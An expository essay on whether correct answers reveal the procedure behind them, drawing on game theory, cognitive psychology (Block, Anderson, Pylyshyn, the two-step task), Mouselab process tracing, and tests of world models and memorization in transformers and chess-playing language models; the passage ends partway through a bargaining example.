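# Whether Correct Answers Can Verify the Reasoning That Produced Them

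## Why different procedures can give the same correct answers

A correct answer is evidence about the reasoning behind it, but the strength of that evidence depends on what other reasoning would have led to the same answer. Teachers face this problem when they mark sums, psychologists when they study planning, and engineers when they want to know whether an AI system works out the consequences of its moves or has learned a trick that usually gives the right one. The problem is especially awkward in sequential decision tasks, such as playing chess, finding the way out of a maze, or haggling over several rounds, where the value of a choice depends on later choices, one's own or another player's.

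The output of a person or system is the move, plan or final answer they give, without any record of how they got there. The procedure, or process, is the sequence of operations that turns the task into the output.

Researchers can study how an answer was produced in several ways. They can record signs of thinking while it happens, such as clicks, eye movements or spoken thoughts, which psychologists call process tracing. They can also read the text a language model often produces before its answer, called its written reasoning or chain of thought. This text has validity if its steps are correct and support the conclusion, and faithfulness if they reflect what determined the answer. It can be valid without being faithful. Inside a neural network, researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a piece of information from the network's internal activity. They can also make a causal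 intervention, which means changing part of the written reasoning or internal activity and checking whether the output changes as predicted. All these methods take more work than collecting answers, so it helps researchers to know first how much they can learn from answers alone.

### One small game, solved four ways

Two players take turns. Player 1 may stop, which ends the game at outcome A, or continue. Player 2 may then stop at B or continue. If Player 2 continues, Player 1 picks C or D. Each outcome has a payoff for each player. Both players can see all the payoffs, and each wants to maximize their own. The table lists Player 1's payoff first.

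| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 3, 1 | 4, 3 | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| Game 2 | 3, 1 | 4, 2 | 2, 3 | 1, 4 |

The games differ only in Player 2's payoffs at B and C, which change places. That is enough to reverse the right first move.

Backward induction solves the task from the last decision to the first. In game 1, Player 1 would choose C at his last decision because it gives him 2 rather than 1. Player 2 would therefore get 2 by continuing and 3 by stopping, so she stops at B. That means Player 1 gets 4 if he continues at his first decision and 3 if he stops, so he should continue. In game 2, his last decision is the same, but Player 2 now gets 3 by continuing to C and only 2 by stopping, so she continues. Player 1 would then end up with 2, so he should stop at his first decision and get 3.

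Forward reasoning with backtracking starts at the first decision and returns to earlier decisions when a better outcome turns out to be unreachable. Player 1 picks the outcome he likes best, which is B in both games, and checks whether play would reach it. That depends on Player 2, and her choice depends on what he would do after her, which is to take C. In game 1 she prefers B to C, so B is reachable and he continues. In game 2 she prefers C to B, so he rules out B, returns to the first decision and tries his next-best outcome, A, which he can get by stopping.

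Two other methods look reasonable but are not sound. With the rival's-favourite shortcut, Player 1 assumes that Player 2 heads for the highest payoff still open to her. In both games that is the 4 at D, so he expects her to continue, sees that he could then get 2 at most, and stops. This is a mistake in game 1, because D is his to choose and he would not choose it. With the bigger-prize shortcut, he continues whenever a larger payoff of his own lies ahead. The 4 at B lies ahead in both games, so he continues in both, but in game 2 he never gets it.

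| Procedure | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Backward induction | continue | stop |
| Forward reasoning with backtracking | continue | stop |
| Rival's-favourite shortcut | stop (wrong) | stop |
| Bigger-prize shortcut | continue | continue (wrong) |

A tester who used only game 1 would mistake the bigger-prize shortcut for sound reasoning, and one who used only game 2 would make the same mistake about the rival's-favourite shortcut. A tester who used both games would detect both shortcuts.

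Backward induction and forward reasoning will give the same answer in any third game, provided neither player is ever indifferent between two outcomes. If Player 1 continues, exactly one outcome, X, will follow. Backward induction finds X and compares it with A. In forward reasoning, Player 1 goes through the outcomes from his most to least preferred and rules out any that some player would turn away from on the way there. Only X and A, which he can take unaided, can remain. He takes whichever he reaches first, which is the one he prefers, so he has made the same comparison. The argument also applies to longer games of this kind.

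The two procedures involve different work, though. If A holds Player 1's highest payoff, forward reasoning ends after one look at his own payoffs, while backward induction still starts at C and D. This difference isn't visible in the moves, so the Marble Drop experiment, which had people play games of this kind, also recorded their eye movements.

### Shortcuts and equivalent procedures

A shortcut gives the same answers as a sound procedure on the inputs tested, but different answers on some others. Equivalent procedures give the same answers on every possible input. In both cases, correct answers on the tested inputs don't show which procedure produced them. Testing more inputs can reveal a shortcut, but it can't distinguish between equivalent procedures.

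A number puzzle that Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, takes over from the philosopher Owen Flanagan contains both cases. A computer receives 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The natural guess is that it hands back whatever it gets. Then it receives 6 and returns 126. Its rule is

(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5) + n,

and the long product is zero for the first five numbers. "Return the input" was a shortcut, and one more input exposed it. But suppose the programmer wrote 2n − n where the rule has its final n. That computer goes through extra steps every time, and no input will ever reveal them: both versions return 727 for 7, 2,528 for 8, and so on without end. Buller draws the general conclusion that if one algorithm turns the inputs into the outputs, indefinitely many do.

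He calls agreement in outputs weak equivalence. Strong equivalence also requires that every intermediate state of one procedure correspond to exactly one state of the other, and that the moves between states match. The two versions of the computer's rule are weakly but not strongly equivalent, as are backward induction and forward reasoning.

Leaving slips aside, a sound procedure gets ten questions out of ten right with probability 1. A shortcut that is right half the time does so with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Ten correct answers are therefore 1,024 times as likely under the sound procedure, and an observer who began at 100 to 1 in favour of the shortcut should end at about 10 to 1 against it. But two sound procedures, such as backward induction and forward reasoning, are equally likely to produce ten correct answers. An observer who began undecided between them should remain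 undecided after any number of correct answers.

Ordinary testing rarely gives evidence as strong as 1,024 to 1, because good shortcuts are right far more than half the time. Arranging each player's payoffs of 1 to 4 in every possible order gives 24 × 24 = 576 games of this shape. The bigger-prize shortcut gives the right first move in 480 of them and the rival's-favourite shortcut in 544, or 94 per cent. Ten right answers on games drawn at random therefore count about 6 to 1 against the bigger-prize shortcut and less than 2 to 1 against the rival's-favourite one. A single right answer on Game 1 is much stronger evidence against the rival's-favourite shortcut, counting 19 to 1 against it even if people press the wrong button one time in twenty.

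So the choice of questions matters more than their number. In *Measuring cognition in economic decisions*, Crawford (2015) grants that a well-designed experiment can in principle separate the decisions that different models imply well enough to infer people's strategic thinking from decisions alone. But he adds that in economically interesting games, this is often close to the limit of what is feasible. For example, when Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta gave people 18 matrix games, the choices did not separate players who pick the best reply to a randomly acting opponent from players who go for the largest payoff in the game.

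Another of Crawford's cases shows that whether two procedures are equivalent can depend on how many rounds the tested games have. In the bargaining games that Johnson, Camerer, Sen and Rymon ran, a player who looks only two rounds ahead makes the same offers as one who solves the whole game, because there are no later rounds to consider. If the games had another round, the limited player would be using a shortcut, since it would ignore that round.

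### Why errors are often more informative

Sound procedures all give the right answer, while unsound ones tend to give different answers from one another. A wrong answer can therefore be stronger evidence than a right one of which procedure produced it. In game 1, three of the four procedures in the table give "continue" and only one gives "stop."

School subtraction is the best-known case. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn describes it in *Constraining Functional Architecture*, a chapter of his book *Computation and Cognition* (1984). Brown and Burton's BUGGY model and the work that followed it relied only on the errors children make, not on reaction times or spoken protocols. To explain mistakes that might look random and silly, the researchers had to postulate many very detailed rules and subprocesses, far more than anyone would have guessed for such a simple task.

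One child subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column, while another borrows a ten when she needs it but forgets to take it off the next column. Both get 57 − 12 right because no column requires borrowing. On 52 − 18, where the correct answer is 34, the first child writes 46 and the second writes 44, so a teacher who knows the two faults can tell them apart.

An error doesn't always reveal the procedure behind it, however. On 52 − 17, both children write 45. With only two possible moves, there is only one way to be wrong. Someone who continues in game 2 may be using the bigger-prize shortcut, or may be choosing myopically, comparing the immediate results (4 at B against 3 at A) and ignoring what follows. In 24 of the 576 games, the bigger-prize and rival's-favourite shortcuts produce the same mistake. Only a pattern of errors over several well-chosen questions can point to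 a cause, and a pupil or program that never errs provides no such pattern.

### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on what kind of information processing produces it. He rejects a refined version of the Turing test, according to which conversational intelligence is just the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks.

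Block asks the reader to imagine every exchange that typists could complete in an hour. The set is enormous but finite, because there are only so many strings of letters that anyone can type in that time. A large and clever team picks out all the exchanges in which one party's contributions make sense, and records them. When a judge types a sentence, a machine finds the recorded exchanges that begin with it, picks one at random and types out its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine looks for exchanges that begin with those three sentences, and the process repeats. The machine's replies are sensible whatever the judge types, but it "has the intelligence of a toaster", in Block's words, because the cleverness belongs to the people who thought up the replies.

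One objection is that, by this argument, every intelligent machine would owe its intelligence to its programmers. Block replies that a machine with general mechanisms for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence. By contrast, if the lookup machine makes a good pun, someone on the team had already thought of that pun for that conversation.

Others might object that Block has merely given "intelligent" a new meaning. He answers with the example of Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves on to the other. People who learn how Jones does it stop calling him a genius, without changing the meaning of any word. Block's argument also does not require all thinkers to work as humans do. He rules out only one kind of processing, and would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours. A later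 reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes his diagnosis and argues that what the machine lacks shows in the nature of its linguistic behaviour, not in its inner processes.

A small version of the conversation machine could play the stopping game from a list of all 576 games, each with its correct first move. The list never errs, so no choice in those games would distinguish someone who reasons from someone reading the list. A game outside the list, with a payoff of 5 or a fourth decision, would distinguish them. The conversation machine is limited in the same way because its list covers only an hour of conversation. Block answers that for a test of any given length, one could in principle make a longer list.

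Such a list is possible only in principle. Nobody could compile one for an hour's talk, so in practice an hour of good conversation is strong evidence that the system is not using one. The argument establishes only that correct behaviour, even in response to everything a tester might have asked, does not by itself show how the system produced it.

### Timing, and Anderson's proof that it may not be enough

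Response times can distinguish procedures that always give the same answers. Buller describes a 1966 experiment in which Sternberg showed people lists of one to six digits for 1.2 seconds and, two seconds later, asked whether a particular digit had been on the list. A search that stops when it finds the digit and a search that always runs to the end always give the same answer. But reaction times grew with the length of the list and did not depend on the digit's position in it, which suggests that people search to the end even after finding the digit.

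Timing can't always show which procedure produced an answer either. In the 1970s, psychologists debated whether the mind stores visual images as something like pictures or as abstract statements called propositions. John Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that no behavioural data, including reaction times, could settle the debate, because a model of one kind can always mimic a model of the other.

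His proof is short. A model encodes a stimulus S as an internal representation I = E(S), transforms that representation by some operation T, and turns the result into a response by a decoding operation D. Take a rival format and a one-to-one map f that translates the model's representations into it, where both f and its inverse f⁻¹ are computable. Now build the rival model from these parts:

- E* = f ∘ E (encode, then translate)
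- T* = f ∘ T ∘ f⁻¹ (translate back, transform, translate again)
- D* = D ∘ f⁻¹ (translate back, then respond)

If the original model moves from I to T(I), the rival moves from f(I) to f(T(I)). After every step, the rival holds a translation of what the original holds, and at the end it gives the same response. Its reaction times can also match if each of its steps takes as long as the corresponding step in the original. Facts about the brain might rule out such timing, but Anderson thought nobody knew enough of them.

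Cooper and Shepard showed people a tilted letter and asked whether it was normal or a mirror image. In a picture model, the mind turns a grid of filled and empty cells by small steps until the letter is upright, then compares it with a stored grid. In a propositional model, the mind holds a list of statements about the letter's lines and angles, and changes the stated angle of tilt by small steps. Both models predict the same answers and can predict the same response times.

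Anderson concluded that, without decisive physiological evidence, psychologists would not be able to establish which format the mind uses, though parsimony and efficiency might narrow the options. Buller distrusts these criteria because Sternberg's subjects seem to have used an inefficient search for a very simple task, so there is no special reason to think the neater of two theories is true. Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, argued that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. He counted among the argument's fallacies the premise that an invertible function relates the corresponding states of rival theories.

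Even if the proof is correct, it shows less than its conclusion may suggest. The rival model copies the original step for step, so the proof leaves open the format in which the mind holds information, but not the order in which it works. Backward induction and forward reasoning take different steps. When A is Player 1's favourite outcome, forward reasoning finishes at once, while backward induction needs three comparisons. The shared answer doesn't reveal which procedure a player used, but timing or eye movements could pick up the difference in steps.

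### Pylyshyn's demand

Pylyshyn thought a psychological model should capture the procedure a person uses. In his 1998 class notes, *What is Cognitive Science?*, he argues that predicting behaviour is not enough to explain it. Computers do arithmetic with binary numbers and shift operations, which is not the method children learn at school. A pocket calculator may therefore agree with a ten-year-old on every sum and still be a poor model of how the child calculates.

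He therefore asks for strong equivalence, which means the model has to go through the same steps as the person, much as a proof has to be right in every line and not only in the last. In the 1984 chapter he takes up a warning from Newell and Simon, two founders of the study of human problem-solving, that if a model's basic operations are too large, the real problem-solving may be hidden inside one of them. For example, someone could model the stopping game with a single step labelled "work out what Player 2 will do". The model would predict every move without showing how the person reasons about Player 2, which is the only part in dispute.

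Evidence of intermediate steps can come from people thinking aloud, from their hand and eye movements, or from the time and attention a task takes. Pylyshyn acknowledges that people make up tidy accounts after the fact and leave out steps, so a step may have happened even if someone doesn't report it. Good evidence can prove that an operation has smaller parts, but it is harder to show that those parts have no parts of their own, and he offers no set of conditions that would guarantee it.

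### The "as if" view

Many economists would reply that none of this matters for their purposes. On the "as if" view, a theory of choice only has to predict choices. People need not do the calculations in the theory, as long as they choose as if they did. Milton Friedman's 1953 example is an expert billiard player, whose shots a theorist can predict by supposing that he works out the mathematics of the table, even though he doesn't. On this view, backward induction is a good theory of anyone who makes the right moves in the stopping game, however that person arrives at them.

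In *The role of process data in the development and testing*, Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Kühberger and Ranyard (2011) distinguish as-if models, which relate the features of a task to the resulting choice, from process models, which also try to describe the mechanism in between. They think it appropriate to give choices priority over other data when a model is meant only to predict outcomes. A single choice often cannot test a description of the mechanism, because the same choice may fit expected utility theory, prospect theory and a couple of simple rules of thumb. A model can also predict choices well while describing the process wrongly. They cite work by Glöckner and Herbold, which found that prospect theory, a leading account of choice under risk, does well as an as-if model but that its assumptions about process must be rejected.

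The stronger reply to the as-if view is that a theory that fits past choices for the wrong reason may stop predicting them correctly when conditions change. Pylyshyn illustrates this with an unknown box that gives out single and double electrical pulses. An observer who watches for long enough can write down a reliable rule for when the two occur side by side: the double pulse comes first except after one particular longer pattern, when the order reverses. The rule predicts the box's output very well but has almost nothing to do with how the box is built. The box is sending English words in Morse code, and the observer has rediscovered the spelling rule "i before e except after c". When the box starts sending French or German, the rule fails.

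Shortcuts fail in the same way. Someone who uses the bigger-prize shortcut and has only played games from the 480 in which it works looks exactly like a backward inducer. The as-if theorist would mispredict every first move he makes in the other 96 games.

The as-if theorist has a stronger case when the procedures are equivalent, because they give the same answers whatever the payoffs. But changing the circumstances of play can still distinguish them, for example if players have too little time to finish. A player interrupted partway through backward induction knows how the game would end but hasn't yet reached the first move, so he may have to guess. If he had been reasoning forward instead, he would already have a favourite outcome in mind and a move that leads towards it. In game 2, the player reasoning forward would continue and get 2 instead of 3.

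## Designing tasks so that choices separate the procedures

To build a behavioural test, a researcher lists the procedures someone might be using and looks for inputs on which those procedures give different answers. In 472 of the 576 stopping games, sound reasoning and both shortcuts lead to the same first move, so only the other 104 can help show which procedure someone used.

Because people make mistakes, the researcher also has to specify how probable each choice is under each procedure. Multiplying the probabilities of all the choices a person made gives the procedure's likelihood, and the procedure with the highest likelihood fits best. The calculation treats errors in the same way as correct choices. It can also include response times, which may favour one of two procedures that always produce the same moves, such as backward induction and forward reasoning.

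### The two-step task

Psychologists often use the two-step task, which Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011, to test whether people plan or repeat what has worked before. On each trial, the player chooses A or B. A leads to place *a* 70 per cent of the time and to place *b* 30 per cent, while B does the reverse. At either place, the player chooses between two more options, each of which may give a reward. The chances of reward drift between 25 and 75 per cent, so the player has to keep learning.

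A model-free learner repeats actions that were rewarded and drops those that weren't, without considering how they led to the reward. A model-based learner uses its knowledge of where each first choice usually leads. The two disagree after a rare transition. Suppose a player chooses A, lands unexpectedly at *b*, and wins. The model-free learner credits A and chooses it again. The model-based learner concludes that *b* is a good place to be and switches to B, which usually leads there.

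A simplified version with one option at each place shows the calculation. Let V(a) and V(b) be the player's estimates of the chance of reward at the two places. The model-based learner values its first choices as

- Q(A) = 0.7 V(a) + 0.3 V(b)
- Q(B) = 0.3 V(a) + 0.7 V(b)

Both estimates start at 0.5, and each outcome moves the relevant one halfway towards 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. After the win at *b*, V(b) rises to 0.75, so A is now worth 0.575 and B 0.675. The model-free learner instead raises the value of A itself to 0.75 and leaves B at 0.5.

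The same reasoning gives a prediction for every kind of trial:

| What happened on the last trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | stay | stay |
| Common transition, no reward | switch | switch |
| Rare transition, reward | stay | switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | switch | stay |

These are only tendencies. A standard rule sets the probability of staying at 1/(1 + e^(−5d)), where d is the value of the last choice minus the value of the alternative, and 5 sets how strictly the player follows the values. In the example, the model-based learner switches with probability 0.62 and the model-free learner with probability 0.22. One switch therefore favours the model-based account by about 2.8 to 1, and the ratios from further trials multiply.

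The number of rewards a player wins is a much worse guide to which procedure the player is using. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated both learners, each tuned to win as often as possible. The model-based learner won on 55.7 per cent of trials and the model-free learner on 55.8 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random play. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also reports that planning brings no advantage in the original task. One reason is that, with 70/30 transitions, the difference in the chance of a reward between the two first options is only 0.4 times the difference between the two places. Even if one place gives a reward 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent, choosing the better first option adds only 20 percentage points to the chance of a reward.

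When experimenters explain the task's structure in advance, people's choices show the model-based pattern, often mixed with the model-free one. It is harder to establish whether only planning could produce the model-based pattern.

### Habits that look like planning

Akam and colleagues wanted a version of the task that animals would find worth the effort. They made the common transitions 80 per cent likely, left one option at each place, and swapped the places' reward chances of 80 and 20 per cent every 50 trials. Planning now earned more rewards, with the model-based learner winning on 64.9 per cent of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4 per cent. But the model-free learner's stay-or-switch pattern now looked model-based, even though it still ignored transitions.

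The false signal was a statistical side effect of the learner's existing preference. When the learner strongly prefers one option, that option is usually the right one. The right option commonly leads to the better place, so choosing it produces more rewarded common trials and more unrewarded rare ones. The learner tends to repeat its choice after those trials simply because it already preferred that option. Akam and colleagues removed the false signal by adding a term to the analysis for whether the last choice was correct. In the original task the effect was tiny, and they did not think it affected the human studies.

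Their second objection is harder to fix. A player could follow a table of habits based only on where the last trial ended:

- reward at *a*: choose A
- reward at *b*: choose B
- no reward at *a*: choose B
- no reward at *b*: choose A

These habits reproduce every entry in the model-based column above, although the player never considers where an option leads. Choices over several trials reveal the habit, because it depends only on the last trial, whereas a model-based learner is also influenced by earlier trials, though less by older ones.

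That check also fails to detect a more elaborate habit. The player keeps a running estimate of which place is currently good, and has learned to choose A when it is *a* and B when it is *b*. In the revised task, a reward at *a* counts 4 to 1 in favour of *a* being the good place, and so does a failure at *b*. Older trials continue to affect the player's choices, which look very much like planning. In the simulations, this player won about as often as the model-based learner.

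Akam and colleagues could still distinguish the elaborate habit from planning by comparing likelihoods, but they had ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each. A person typically completes about 200 trials, of which some 60 have rare transitions. The comparison also depended on including the elaborate habit among the candidate models. The model-based account fitted the habit's choices better than either of the standard model-free accounts did, so a researcher who considered only those three accounts would have mistaken the habit for planning.

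Despite this objection, planning remains the more plausible account of most human results, because people in these experiments knew the structure from the start and played too few trials to pick up such regularities easily. The case for planning is weaker for heavily trained animals. It is also debatable whether the elaborate habit is a rival to planning, since Akam and colleagues describe its picture of the world as a kind of world model that approximates planning with less computation.

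One remedy is to reverse the transitions occasionally, so that A starts leading mostly to *b*. After a reward at *a*, the right choice is then B, and the old habits lead to the wrong one. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a task of this kind. A habit could still produce the right choices if it tracked both which place was good and which way the transitions ran, but it would have to be much more complicated.

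Another remedy is to look for planning directly, in people's gaze or brain activity. In a brain-imaging experiment, twenty people played a two-step game without rare transitions. Each trial began with a choice between two faces or between two tools. One face and one tool always led to pictures of body parts, and the other face and tool always led to scenes. Someone who used this structure would use a reward won after choosing a face to guide the next choice between tools, while a simple model-free learner would not. People's choices partly fit both patterns.

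But a person could also give credit to both the face and the matching tool when the reward arrived, and never look ahead. To check, the researchers measured brain activity while people made their first choice, in areas that respond to body parts or scenes. On a quarter of trials, grey boxes replaced the second set of pictures, so seeing the pictures could not explain the activity. People whose choices were more model-based showed more activity for the kind of picture they had chosen to see next. This is direct evidence of looking ahead at the time of choice, although it comes from a modest correlation (p = 0.036) in a small group. Brain imaging is also too slow to show the order in which people considered the possibilities, and some people may also have credited both the face and the tool when the reward arrived.

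### Estimating search depth from moves

In longer games, researchers often want to know how far ahead someone looks. Van Opheusden and colleagues (2023) estimated this from people's moves in four-in-a-row, played on a 4-by-9 board. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* describes a closely related model. The model scores each position and builds a tree of possible continuations, starting with the most promising. As the tree grows, the scores of later positions update the values of the moves that lead to them. A stopping parameter controls how long the tree keeps growing. The average estimated from the human data was 636 expansions of the tree, which corresponds to looking about five moves ahead.

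The researchers inferred those 636 expansions from people's moves by looking for the parameter values that made those moves most probable. The resulting depth is an estimate of how far people looked ahead, assuming they scored positions and searched roughly as the model does.

The scoring rule matters because a player with good judgement can find the same move with less search. Suppose an opponent has two adjacent pieces with plenty of empty squares on either side. If she adds a third, she may threaten to complete the line at both ends, and one move can't block both. A player can discover this by looking four moves ahead: his move elsewhere, her third piece, his block and her win. Another player might have learned that open pairs are dangerous, and block one at once. If the model's scoring rule gives open pairs too little weight, the model can only account for the second player's block by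 assuming a deep search he never made.

*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* compares people with simulated planners that look from one to eight steps ahead on gem-collecting puzzles. For each group of puzzles, people's first attempts best matched the planner with the minimum depth the puzzles required. This suggests that people plan only as far as they need to. But someone who reached a five-step solution by a good rule of thumb would also match the five-step planner, so the result can't show that every successful player looked five steps ahead.

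A likelihood comparison ranks only the models on the list, and the winner may still be poor. *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* uses networks trained on a very large set of four-in-a-row games to estimate the noise ceiling, which is the best prediction any model could achieve given that people are inconsistent. A planning model that falls well below the ceiling is missing something predictable about people's choices. One that reaches it predicts moves about as well as possible, but a habit that produces the same moves would reach it too.

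### The taxi model's street map

The same approach works for AI systems that give correct outputs. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on directions for journeys through Manhattan. Each set of directions consisted of a starting point, a destination and turns such as "north" or "east". One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes on maps with altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. All three almost always predicted a legal next turn, and the first found the true shortest route for 97 per cent of new journeys.

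Legal next turns are weak evidence of a coherent map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate why with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, will make a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full. A tester has to look at longer sequences of moves to find out whether a program tracks the state of the board.

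Vafa and colleagues devised two tests of whether a network has a coherent map. In the compression test, two different routes reach the same intersection with the same destination still ahead. A network with a coherent map should allow exactly the same continuations after both. In the distinction test, the routes end in different situations. If a continuation is possible after only one of them, the network should allow it only after that one. A network counted as allowing a continuation if it gave every turn in it a probability above 1 per cent. The researchers also forced the networks to take detours by sometimes replacing their chosen turn with the legal turn they rated least likely.

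| Training routes | Compression score | Distinction score (recall) | Valid routes when one turn in ten is a forced detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100% |

A perfect map would score 1.00 on both tests and give valid routes every time. The first two networks were excellent at the task they trained on but nearly useless after a few detours. The random-walk network did far better, but it produced valid routes only 51 per cent of the time when three out of four turns were forced. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map its routes implied, and found streets pointing in impossible directions and passing over one another. They concluded that the networks were far from recovering the real map.

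Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) later looked inside the random-walk network and reached a different explanation in *World Modeling in Transformers*. They found that the network contains a highly faithful map of intersections and streets, and that changing its internal record of the taxi's position changes where the taxi goes. Its errors come mainly from losing track of that position on long and unusual journeys. When they repeated the compression test on 146 pairs of routes, 94 pairs failed, but in every pair the network's internal activity placed the taxi at the correct shared intersection after both routes. The errors came later, when the continuation took the taxi into unfamiliar conditions.

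Vafa and colleagues were right that the outputs were incoherent, and the detours showed that this mattered in practice. But incoherent outputs could come from a bad map or from poor use of a good one, and their tests could not distinguish these causes. Beckmann and colleagues analyzed only the random-walk network in detail, so the two networks whose performance collapsed after a few detours may have much worse maps.

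Other researchers have used the tests to improve training. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression and detour scores when networks learn to predict several turns at once, although its detours affect only one turn in a hundred. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next item in the sequence, which encourages it to summarize the past consistently. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) uses a different kind of test, which gives a trained network a little new information and examines how the network extrapolates. If the network has learned Newtonian mechanics from the paths of planets, for example, its predictions should match Newtonian forces.

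### Remembered and newly computed chess

Testers usually don't know what was in a commercial language model's training data. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (first titled *Trapped in the past?*), Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) tried to get around this by using chess positions at three levels of familiarity, with 500 positions at each level. The familiar ones had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players. For the intermediate ones, they played ten random legal moves for each side from the normal starting position and discarded any position that appeared in the database. For the least familiar ones, they placed pieces at random, subject to a few rules.

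A model that relies on remembered games should do worse as positions become less familiar. A model that works out its moves should also find some positions harder than others, but it should still obey the rules, which are the same on every board. The share of legal moves is therefore more informative than the quality of play. When models gave their moves by naming the starting and target squares, the results for OpenAI's GPT-5 were:

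| GPT-5 setting | Familiar | Intermediate | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal reasoning | 97% legal | 79% legal | 35% legal |
| Moderate reasoning | 100% legal | 100% legal | 88% legal |

With little or no reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also made illegal moves in 52 and 72 per cent of scrambled positions, respectively, compared with about 2 per cent or less of familiar ones. Some of Claude's failures were answers that ran past the length limit, but its illegal-move rate was still 54 per cent without them.

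The results show that GPT-5 with moderate reasoning doesn't merely look up positions it has seen. The scrambled boards almost certainly weren't in its training data, yet it usually found a legal move. Its legal moves on those boards lost an average of 1.9 pawns' worth of advantage, compared with 5.4 for those it made with minimal reasoning.

Pleiss and colleagues suggest that written reasoning mainly helps models use what they remember, but the evidence is weak. They note that extra reasoning cut the average loss by a smaller proportion on scrambled boards (65 per cent) than on familiar ones (77 per cent). But the largest proportional reduction (85 per cent) was on intermediate boards, which, like the scrambled ones, were not in the database, and the largest absolute reduction was on the scrambled boards.

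The scrambled boards were less familiar, but they also put the player to move in check far more often, in 54 per cent of positions compared with 0.4 per cent of familiar ones. A player in check has to deal with the threat to the king. With moderate reasoning, GPT-5 made illegal moves in 22 per cent of scrambled positions with check and only 0.9 per cent of those without, so almost all its remaining illegal moves came from failing to notice or answer check. Check is not the whole explanation, because every model made illegal moves more often on scrambled boards than on intermediate ones even when the player was not in check. But a third account, in which a model works out moves and is bad at seeing checks, fits GPT-5's results at least as well as reliance on memory does.

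Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that they could not vary familiarity separately from board layout and had no human results on the same positions. They propose testing rare but reachable positions with the same material and number of legal moves as familiar ones, which would remove some of the competing explanations.

*Beyond Memorization* (2026) also tests newer reasoning models on problems they haven't seen, so they can't succeed by repeating a memorized answer. It asks GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast to design simple abstract machines, then checks the machines exhaustively. A correct machine could still come from more than one method of design.

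*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) asks models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 to write out a game's states, actions and consequences, then compares the result with a reference version for up to three moves from the start. As in the bargaining games that Crawford discusses, the length of the test determines which mistakes can appear. A set of rules that first goes wrong on the fourth move would match the reference perfectly.

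## Recording which information people open before they choose

When people's choices don't show which of two procedures they used, researchers can record what they look at before they choose. A program called Mouselab does this by hiding the numbers in a task behind boxes on the screen. To see a number, the player has to move the mouse onto its box or, in some versions, click on it. The software logs which boxes the player opens, in what order and for how long. In experiments on games, opening a box is usually free and players can do it as often as they like. They aren't allowed to take notes, and the numbers change from game to game, so they have to keep opening boxes.

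Crawford's (2006) *Look-Ups as the Windows of the Strategic Soul* sets out two assumptions that connect the log to the player's reasoning. The first, occurrence, is that if a procedure depends on a hidden number, anyone using it must open the box containing that number at least once. Under this assumption, a player who never opens the box can't have used any procedure that needs the number, whatever he chose, although he might have guessed the number from earlier games. Opening the box doesn't show that he used the number, because he may have looked out of curiosity and ignored it.

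The second assumption, adjacency, is that players open numbers one after the other when they are comparing or combining them. If so, the order in which they open the boxes shows the order of the calculation. This assumption is less secure than the first, since a player could open everything in any order, memorize it and calculate in their head. Crawford still thinks adjacency is a reasonable working assumption. Players open the same boxes repeatedly, which they wouldn't need to do if they had memorized the contents.

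Records of what people looked at can help show how they reasoned when their choices don't, as in the matrix games of Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta. Crawford reports that adding data on which boxes people opened shifted the estimates towards players who pick the best reply to a randomly acting opponent and away from players who go for the largest payoff. Part of the reason is that almost any search is compatible with going for the largest payoff, so a search that fits this strategy is only weak evidence that the player used it.

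### Bargaining over a shrinking amount

By the early 1990s, economists knew that people who bargain over several rounds make more generous offers than backward induction predicts for selfish players. They disagreed about whether people were being fair, feared that a low offer would provoke a refusal, or hadn't worked out the later rounds. *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (Johnson, Camerer and colleagues, 2002) used Mouselab to find out which.

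In their game, Player 1 offers Player 2 a share of $5.00. If she refuses, the amount shrinks to $2.50 and she makes him an offer. If he refuses, it shrinks to $1.25 and he makes the last offer. If she refuses that, both get nothing. The boxes contained the three amounts, which varied slightly from game to game.

Backward induction starts with the last round, where Player 1 can keep almost all of the $1.25. In the second round, Player 2 therefore has to offer him $1.25, which leaves her with $1.25. So in the first round he needs to offer her only $1.25, and he keeps $3.75. In general, the right opening offer is the second amount minus the third. The first amount doesn't affect this offer, as long as that amount is large enough.

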